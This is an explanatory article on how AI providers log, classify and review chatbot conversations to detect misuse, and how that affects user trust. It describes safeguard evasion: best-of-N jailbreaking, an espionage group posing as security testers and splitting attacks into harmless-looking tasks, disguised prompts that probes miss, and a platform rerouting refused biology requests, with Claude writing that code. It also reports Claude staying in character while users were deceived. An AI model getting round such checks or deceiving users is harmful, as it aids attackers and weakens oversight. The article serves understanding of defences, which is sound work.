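# AI providers' monitoring for misuse and its effect on user trust around the world

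## What do AI providers record, and why does it matter who can read it?

In misuse monitoring, an AI provider scans, stores and reviews what people do with its models to find breaches of its rules or signs of serious harm, such as fraud, hacking, weapons work or planned violence. The large chatbot companies all reserve the right to do this, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) in the United States, Mistral AI in France and DeepSeek in China. A provider cannot stop abuse without seeing how people use its models, but monitoring leaves it holding records that other people want, and its customers know or suspect this.

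Search engines and e-mail services also keep records, but chatbot records differ mainly in how much personal detail they contain. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the law professor Christakis gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that three weeks of headaches and nausea have left them terrified, and that they have not told their wife. A search engine would probably have received only two or three keywords.

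### The path of a prompt

When someone types a question about a medication into ChatGPT on a phone, only that person and anyone who controls the phone, such as an employer that manages work devices, can read it. When the user presses send, the app encrypts the text with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. The internet provider can tell that the phone is exchanging data with OpenAI, and roughly how much, but cannot read the words.

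TLS protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and the provider is one of the ends. Its servers, or a contractor's, decrypt the message. OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses. Many people know the word "encrypted" from messaging apps such as Signal, where the company relays messages between people but cannot read them. With a chatbot, the company's own computer is the recipient, and the model ordinarily needs readable text to compute an answer. Confidential computing, which uses hardware designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading the data inside, is a partial solution.

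The model writes its reply on the server, while classifiers (automated systems that label a conversation as likely or unlikely to break a rule) check the exchange. If the model uses an outside tool, the tool's operator receives whatever the model sends and keeps it under its own policy. If the user reached the model through another firm's app, such as a bank's help desk, that firm can also see the conversation.

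After the model replies, the provider stores the exchange, often in two forms. OpenAI makes this distinction for its API, the interface businesses use to build on its models. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, while abuse monitoring logs are kept to enforce OpenAI's rules. Those logs may contain prompts, replies and the classifiers' results.

Providers differ in who can read stored conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and xAI's Grok. All five providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but only Gemini warns users of this in its interface. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the readers include outside contractors. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them out, though this helps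 less if the chat itself contains a name. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes a narrower rule for businesses that use its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the user's view at once, but OpenAI schedules its erasure within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted and temporary chats, as VentureBeat reported.

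### How long the companies keep it

Retention, or how long a provider keeps prompts, outputs and account records, differs by product and by contract. The figures for Claude below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for business customers, *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google has separate rules for developers, in *Abuse monitoring*, and for cloud customers, in its cloud documentation. The Mistral figures come from Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the company revised in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). A dash in DeepSeek's row means that the figure is missing, not that the data was deleted.

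| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No fixed period; longer for security or legal reasons | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | No fixed period; longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | OpenAI, November 2026 |
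| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity saving off | Up to 3 years once a human has reviewed them | Google, May 2026 |
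| Gemini API for developers | 55 days | No separate period | Google, February 2026 |
| Google Cloud | No monitoring log for most Google models; up to 30 days for designated advanced models | Prompts up to 90 days | Google, November 2026 |
| Mistral chat, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat or the account | No separate period | Mistral AI, November 2025 |
| Mistral API | 30 days | No separate period | Mistral AI, November 2025 |
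| DeepSeek, consumer | —; used for training by default | —; staff may read chats | Christakis, February 2026 |

Providers tend to keep flagged conversations longest, and under Anthropic's rule an automated flag is enough to trigger the longer storage. If a classifier wrongly flags a novelist's poisoning scene (a false positive), Anthropic could keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. Mistral, a European company, keeps its business log for 30 days, the same as OpenAI. Google logs flagged prompts for 90 days when Cloud customers have accepted its online terms, but by default it exempts those with a negotiated master agreement.

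The companies' own pages are not always consistent. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a developer page current in December 2026, states that the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models and for features that need storage. This seems inconsistent with the 30-day figure in the table, unless "within 30 days" also covers immediate deletion.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

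Businesses that find 30 days too long can ask for zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs, usually with stated exceptions. The provider's servers still receive the text, decrypt it and run classifiers on it. Approval is at the provider's discretion. Under Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*, applicants must give a legitimate reason, and the company may refuse. Anthropic does not offer it to ordinary consumers on any plan, and Mistral AI does not offer it for its chat product.

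Zero-retention promises have significant exceptions. They generally don't cover features that must store data to work, such as file uploads and batch jobs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also excludes images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract, and it also keeps the classifier results. Both companies also retain data when the law requires it.

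In June 2026 Anthropic added a different kind of exception, requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. This applied even to customers who had zero-retention contracts for older models. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can only be detected across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each looks unremarkable alone, so a system that discards each one before the next arrives will miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the later models under the same default, along with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers.

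OpenAI responded in August with a preview of a system meant to find such patterns without giving its staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. Anthropic followed in September with its own version, in which the customer can hold the logs. The phrase "zero data retention" has thus come to cover some data that is stored. Under Anthropic's newer arrangement, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Google likewise counts 30-day logs as zero retention when they are kept in the customer's own cloud environment and Google's staff may not review them. The distinction matters to anyone worried about legal demands, because somebody still holds the log.

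### Training, monitoring and government access

Much of the public worry about chatbot privacy is about whether companies will use people's conversations to train their next models. Christakis found that all five providers in his comparison do this by default with consumer chats, though users can opt out. Providers usually exclude business data by default. OpenAI, for example, has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in.

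Opting out of training does not stop misuse monitoring. In OpenAI's list of API functions, the entry for training is "No" for every function, but the entry for abuse monitoring is 30 days for most of them. If a Gemini user turns off activity saving, Google does not use their future chats for training unless they send feedback. Google still stores those chats for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers to protect "Google, our users, and the public". Mistral also treats zero retention and the training opt-out as separate controls.

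Misuse monitoring and model training overlap somewhat. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lets the company use flagged conversations to train the models its safety team works with, even if the user has not agreed to training in general. On Claude's consumer plans, Anthropic also keeps data longer if the user consents to training, which leaves more for others to find later.

Governments can also gain access to user data, and the decision may not be the provider's. In compelled disclosure, a subpoena, court order, warrant or intelligence directive requires the company to hand data over. In a referral, the company itself decides to tell the police about a user. A training opt-out blocks neither. Users can influence how much there is to disclose, because a provider cannot produce a conversation it no longer has. But even when the content (what someone typed, uploaded or generated)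 is gone, the provider generally still has non-content data, such as the name, e-mail address and payment records on the account.

### From monitoring to lost trust

The fear that monitoring will drive users away rests on a chain of four steps:

1. Monitoring needs logs.
2. Other people can obtain the logs.
3. Users come to believe that this will happen.
4. Users leave, or hold back what they would otherwise have typed.

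Some AI providers store users' conversations to check for misuse. In May 2024, Mistral began keeping API users' prompts and outputs for 30 days to "monitor abuse", as Open Terms Archive recorded in *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024). Monitoring does not always require storage, because a classifier can judge a single exchange as it happens and save nothing, but detecting slow or scattered misuse does require a record. A court, the police or a thief who breaks in can each obtain stored text by a different route, and the legal routes vary a good deal in how much they require.

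Users can underestimate or overestimate who has access to their chats. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a Deloitte survey in which 62% of those who used generative AI said they would talk to a chatbot about their own medical questions. People like these may confide freely in a service that keeps everything. Overestimating access can also do harm, as when someone doesn't ask what to do about a friend's overdose because they wrongly believe that the police read every chat. One well-publicized case can alarm many people whose data nobody has accessed.

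The 2025 preservation order had something of this effect. VentureBeat quoted a user's angry post, viewed more than a million times, about "deleted" chats that a judge might examine. It also quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, who said that paying API customers might well switch to providers whose retention policies the order did not undercut. Neither quotation shows that customers left, since the post was a complaint and Willison's remark was a prediction.

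The evidence from business customers is firmer. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. The page announces a product built to solve that problem, so Anthropic had a reason to stress it, but the company was also admitting a drawback of its own rule. Customers gave fairly mundane reasons: they had contracts to update, clients to notify of a new data vendor, and rules to follow on who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Retention evidently put some buyers off, but it is harder to tell from their complaints whether fear of governments had much to do with it.

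## How do providers detect misuse?

Providers look for misuse at several points, beginning with the model's refusal and ending, for a small share of accounts, with a staff member reading the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles one kind of misuse, planned violence, from start to finish.

If a user asks ChatGPT how to get a gun past the guards at a stadium, it should refuse, because OpenAI trains the model to decline requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. OpenAI also wants the model to answer neutral questions about violence, such as those from a student writing about a past attack, but without operational detail. OpenAI admits that the line between the two kinds of request can be subtle.

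A refusal stops only one answer, and the user can rephrase the question and try again. Training alone does not make models refuse reliably enough, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies separate systems that watch for harmful requests.

### Classifiers, hashes and blocklists

OpenAI's automated tools include classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers made from Claude models. Several of these classifiers can run at once, each detecting one type of harm. A reasoning model takes longer and costs more than a classifier, but it can work through an ambiguous conversation before judging it.

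Hash matching finds known images of child sexual abuse using hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from files. Anthropic compares the hashes of images that users upload to its own products with databases of known material. The software can recognize an image without any employee looking at it. A newly made image has no entry in the database, so the provider needs other tools to find it. A blocklist is simpler. The system blocks anything on the list, which might include words, web addresses or accounts. OpenAI does not describe what is on its lists.

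Text classifiers can check the prompt, the reply, or both together. A list of quantities and temperatures could be for bread or for an explosive, and the prompt usually makes clear which. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that reads the reply alongside the prompt while the model is still writing, so it can stop a reply partway through.

Providers can also use milder responses than blocking. If a classifier detects that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the model's reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's message.

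Anthropic also passed some requests from Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. The same question soon got a normal answer. Users were angrier about a rule under which Anthropic lowered the quality of its help with training advanced language models without telling them. Some critics argued that this secrecy made it hard to trust any of the company's releases. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave way within days and promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request.

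### Activation probes

Having a second language model read every conversation is expensive, and could double the provider's computing costs if that model is about as capable as the one it checks. An activation probe is a much cheaper alternative.

As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, and they carry information about what the text means. To build a probe, engineers collect the activations for prompts that they have labelled harmful or harmless, then train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest design, the probe has a list of learned weights, *w*. For a prompt of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it computes

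score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. In Google's tests, probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models doing the same job.

Averaging works badly on long prompts, because one harmful request among hundreds of pages of code barely moves the average. The simple probe missed 99% of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues placed in very long prompts. Their preferred design, which takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, missed 3%.

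A probe can also work as the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap test handles the clear cases and a costlier one handles the rest. Google's version treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score falls below one threshold and as harmful if it exceeds a second, higher one. It sends prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge them. Such a cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In the version that the paper highlights, the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash. The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and overlap.

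The table compares the preferred probe with Flash, each used alone. The first row covers ordinary coding requests, and all the other prompts concern hacking or computer security.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
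| Short, direct attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests that another model had disguised | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Security teachers and professionals will see more than their share of false alarms, because someone who asks how hackers got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 is far more likely to set off either system than someone fixing a spreadsheet formula. The team accepted this deliberately when it set the thresholds. It counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question as less serious than a miss.

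The high miss rates on disguised requests are also a problem. Google has put probes of this type into Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran a cascade on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", meaning that the system scored live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of those queries presumably deserved refusal, so the 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that read every exchange.

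### Misuse that shows only over time

Providers cannot detect some misuse from a single exchange. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that examines one click at a time cannot distinguish between the two.

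In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it later developed a method for detecting misuse. A language model first condenses each exchange into a summary of a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what that user seems to be doing. The report includes a harm rating and cites typical exchanges so that a person can check the conclusion against the original text.

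Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. The reports on whole accounts are harder to grade because they involve more inference. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions had not specifically mentioned such attempts. But apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful activity it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

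In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*). Its April 2026 account applies the same idea to violence, explaining that a long conversation, or several conversations, can suggest something more worrying even when a single message may seem harmless.

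### The technical case for keeping logs

Real-time blocking can stop a harmful reply before the user reads it, but the provider needs stored records to connect that reply with the same person's earlier requests or with requests from another account.

Anthropic defends its 30-day rule for the most capable Claude models with examples of crimes that take many steps, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which criminals steal files and demand payment. It also gives the example of stolen passwords. A thief who gets into a company's account may send requests that look ordinary but differ from what the account normally does, which Anthropic says is difficult to notice without monitoring the account's traffic. OpenAI makes much the same argument about people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It adds that the wider context also helps to identify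 legitimate work.

Storing conversations also lets providers run slower, more careful checks. Anthropic uses "more powerful offline classifiers", which work outside the live conversation, to look for attempts to get around its safeguards. Human reviewers, too, can read a flagged conversation only if the provider has kept it.

A small experiment covering two kinds of harm gives the argument some support. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found that a monitor judging each session separately caught 45% of the misuse, while two monitors that looked across a user's sessions caught 72% and 75%. The monitor that caught 75% kept only a short record of what each user had obtained, which suggests that a provider can detect patterns without keeping the full text. Staff would still need the text to check whether a flag was right.

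The case for keeping some record of past use is therefore strong, but the case for storing 30 days of full text on the provider's own systems is weaker. In their announcements, Anthropic and OpenAI explain why patterns matter but give no figures for how much misuse a longer window catches. Anthropic also evidently considers the risk of not storing text tolerable for some customers, since businesses on its temporary zero-retention option can use several of the same models with storage off and the real-time classifiers still running.

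### Why most alarms are false

Violent plans are so rare in chatbot conversations that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Of 100 million conversations, suppose that 100 contain a real plan for violence. A classifier catches 90% of the real plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It therefore returns 90 real plans and about 100,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are real is

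90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. Now suppose that a second, independent check examines everything the classifier flagged, and keeps 90% of the real plans and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real plans | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 |
| After the second check | 81 | about 1,000 |

If staff read everything the classifier flagged, they would read about 100,000 innocent people's conversations to find 90 plans. At five minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time reviewer. With the second check, they would read only about 1,000 innocent conversations, which would take one reviewer a little over two weeks, but the second check would miss nine more plans, for a total of 19. About 12 of every 13 conversations that reached a reviewer would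 still be harmless.

The two checks may not be independent, because a thriller writer's detailed murder plot might set off both for the same reason. If the second check let through 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, staff would read about 10,000 innocent conversations.

The calculation also shows why a published detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. When users had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the cases, but they were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At a 10% rate, the 100 million conversations in the example would produce 10 million false alarms. A provider would need a much lower false-alarm rate, and its monitor would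 then catch less misuse.

The monitors' timing was also poor. The researchers gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Even the best monitor did so in only about half of the split-up tasks. The monitors lost credit almost entirely for flagging too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

Most monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, but a provider looking for people who plan violence might disagree. If ChatGPT refuses the question about the stadium, for example, OpenAI may still want someone to read the rest of the conversation. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on whether the monitor is meant to stop the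 model from doing harm or to find dangerous users. Searching for dangerous users exposes more refused requests to human readers.

A single language model wrote the continuations of all these transcripts, so the percentages may not carry over to real users.

### Human review, warnings and bans

Trained reviewers assess the accounts and conversations that OpenAI's automated systems flag. They look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying phrase but misinterpret it. Reviewers may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or refer the case for deeper investigation. In the most serious cases, OpenAI tells the police.

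When Anthropic's reviewers checked the reports on computer use, they started with the report on the account. If it suggested a breach, they read the prompts it cited and then a random sample of the user's other prompts. The sample protects the user against a report based on a few unrepresentative exchanges, but it also exposes prompts that no system had flagged to human review. The number of flags therefore understates how much harmless text people read.

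Penalties range from a warning to a ban. Anthropic warns users when it believes that their prompts break its rules. For businesses that build on its models, the warnings depend on how much rule-breaking it sees across the whole API account, so a firm with a public chatbot may be held responsible for what its own customers type. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests, such as signing up from a country it does not serve. The 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 may include such cases.

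OpenAI's policy for serious breaches is to disable the account immediately, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do this, it has to link accounts that may have different names and e-mail addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals. A banned Claude user can still log in to delete the account or, with some restrictions, export its data.

### Identity checks

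In 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to prove who they are. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates the relevant change to 8 July and limits it to consumer accounts. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the policy's list of possible data includes facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face that software can compare. Organizations follow a separate process and give their legal name, address and registration number.

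It is less clear who will face an identity check. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on X that the change affected only a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, as the Miami Herald reported. On that account, the check helps people whom a classifier has wrongly flagged. Anthropic's own page gives broader grounds for a check, including access to "certain capabilities", "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures, any of which could affect users under no suspicion. OpenAI also occasionally asks for government identification to confirm that people are eligible to use its services, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

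A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems. It promises not to train models on the images or share them for marketing. Anthropic decides how long the records are kept, but its verification page does not say how long that is. A user who fails verification can retry several times and then ask for help through a form.

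An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and it may help an innocent user keep an account. It also links the account to a passport and a face, when it may previously have been linked only to an e-mail address. Anthropic promises not to share this information, with an exception for valid legal demands.

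## How much misuse has monitoring stopped?

Misuse monitoring has interrupted spying, fraud and propaganda, but in most of the cases that companies describe in detail, the users had already done part of what they planned. AI providers publish how many accounts they ban but not how much harm the bans prevent. Individual cases are more informative because they show how far an operation had got when the provider stepped in, and sometimes what its operators did next.

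### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into organizations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, which targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

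The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Members of the group chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times carrying out several operations a second.

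These tactics got the group past Anthropic's safeguards at first, but its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. Anthropic gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the group had been active.

By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search internal databases and pick out proprietary information. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans. Claude's errors also hindered the group, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery,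 and the operators had to check its results.

### Romance scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Social media ads for a fake dating agency led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which directed them to the messaging app Telegram. Workers there used ChatGPT and automated messages to gain their trust and press them to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks". The scammers also used ChatGPT for tax advice, with a few giving their occupation as "scammer", for translation between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and for daily reports estimating how much more each victim could pay.

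OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. It does not explain how it found them or how long they had been active. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures, but thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The ban took away the tool the scammers used for translation and copywriting. They may still have had their Telegram accounts, advertising and ways of collecting money, and OpenAI does not report whether the scam continued.

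Anthropic had better figures for a network of more than 20 dating apps, because Claude was writing the conversations. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Chinese studio behind the apps advertised them as fully human and hired some real people for video calls to make the rest seem genuine.

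The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that users were being deceived into paying. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and other AI companies, but only after tens of thousands of people had talked to the bots.

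### Influence operations

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but the operation went ahead without it, and at the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing, so a ban from ChatGPT does not stop anyone from using one.

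OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and cartoons on several sites, but almost nobody had looked at them. The most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. According to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals may have limited its audience more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

OpenAI mainly gained information, which it had only because the user pasted internal reports into ChatGPT. The reports described more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese government. One was to announce the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that such images were spreading online, which supports the user's account.

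Another investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT accounts promoting the institute very likely originated in Russia, although the institute's website gave an address in Israel. The site published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

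Fortune (2026) found nothing published before October 2025 in archived copies of the website, which suggests the site had been active for about ten months when OpenAI exposed it. One listed author did not know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. The institute rejects the claim that it is not a legitimate think tank.

The campaign's posts typically received few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Its operators had used ChatGPT for promotion, not for the website's articles, so banning them left the site in place. Here too, exposing the campaign probably achieved more than banning its operators.

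A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience. But Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, so some of those it stopped would presumably have failed anyway.

### What the totals count

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. The table covers three of these periods, and its last column is calculated from the company's rounded figures.

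| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans of Claude users rose more than sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number of dangerous users did not necessarily rise as much, because the stated grounds for bans also widened. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. By July 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves.

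One person or company can also account for many bans. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot accessed Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, partly to collect answers for training its own models. Banning those accounts protects Anthropic's business at least as directly as it protects the public.

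Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 11% of those appealed. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably much lower, because innocent customers have more reason to appeal than someone with thousands of fake accounts. It is probably also higher than 42,000, since some innocent people will have given up or gone elsewhere.

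A much smaller set of accounts is more informative about serious misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail, so 832 is not the total. Two-thirds of the users used Claude to help develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The team scored each user's intentions and abilities, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but the figures contain no evidence that bans discouraged the more dangerous users.

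Both companies also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports. The difference may reflect how many people use each service and how many images they upload, so it does not show that OpenAI is better at detection.

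About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in the databases, and 193 concerned other dangers, such as grooming or trafficking. These categories don't account for the remaining 254 reports. Hash matching is probably the most clearly successful part of misuse monitoring, because it looks for images that someone has already identified as abuse, so false positives are unlikely. Neither company's totals show how many reports led to an arrest or helped a child.

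### Where banned users go

The companies have seen users respond to losing an account by opening another, switching to a different provider or running an open-weight model.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Such research can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm. The company banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

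The operator then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. One of the software's tests failed if a question that Claude would normally refuse went to Claude instead of another model. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

The operators of a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 also returned to ChatGPT and tried to make videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that using ChatGPT alongside other companies' tools was becoming more common by then.

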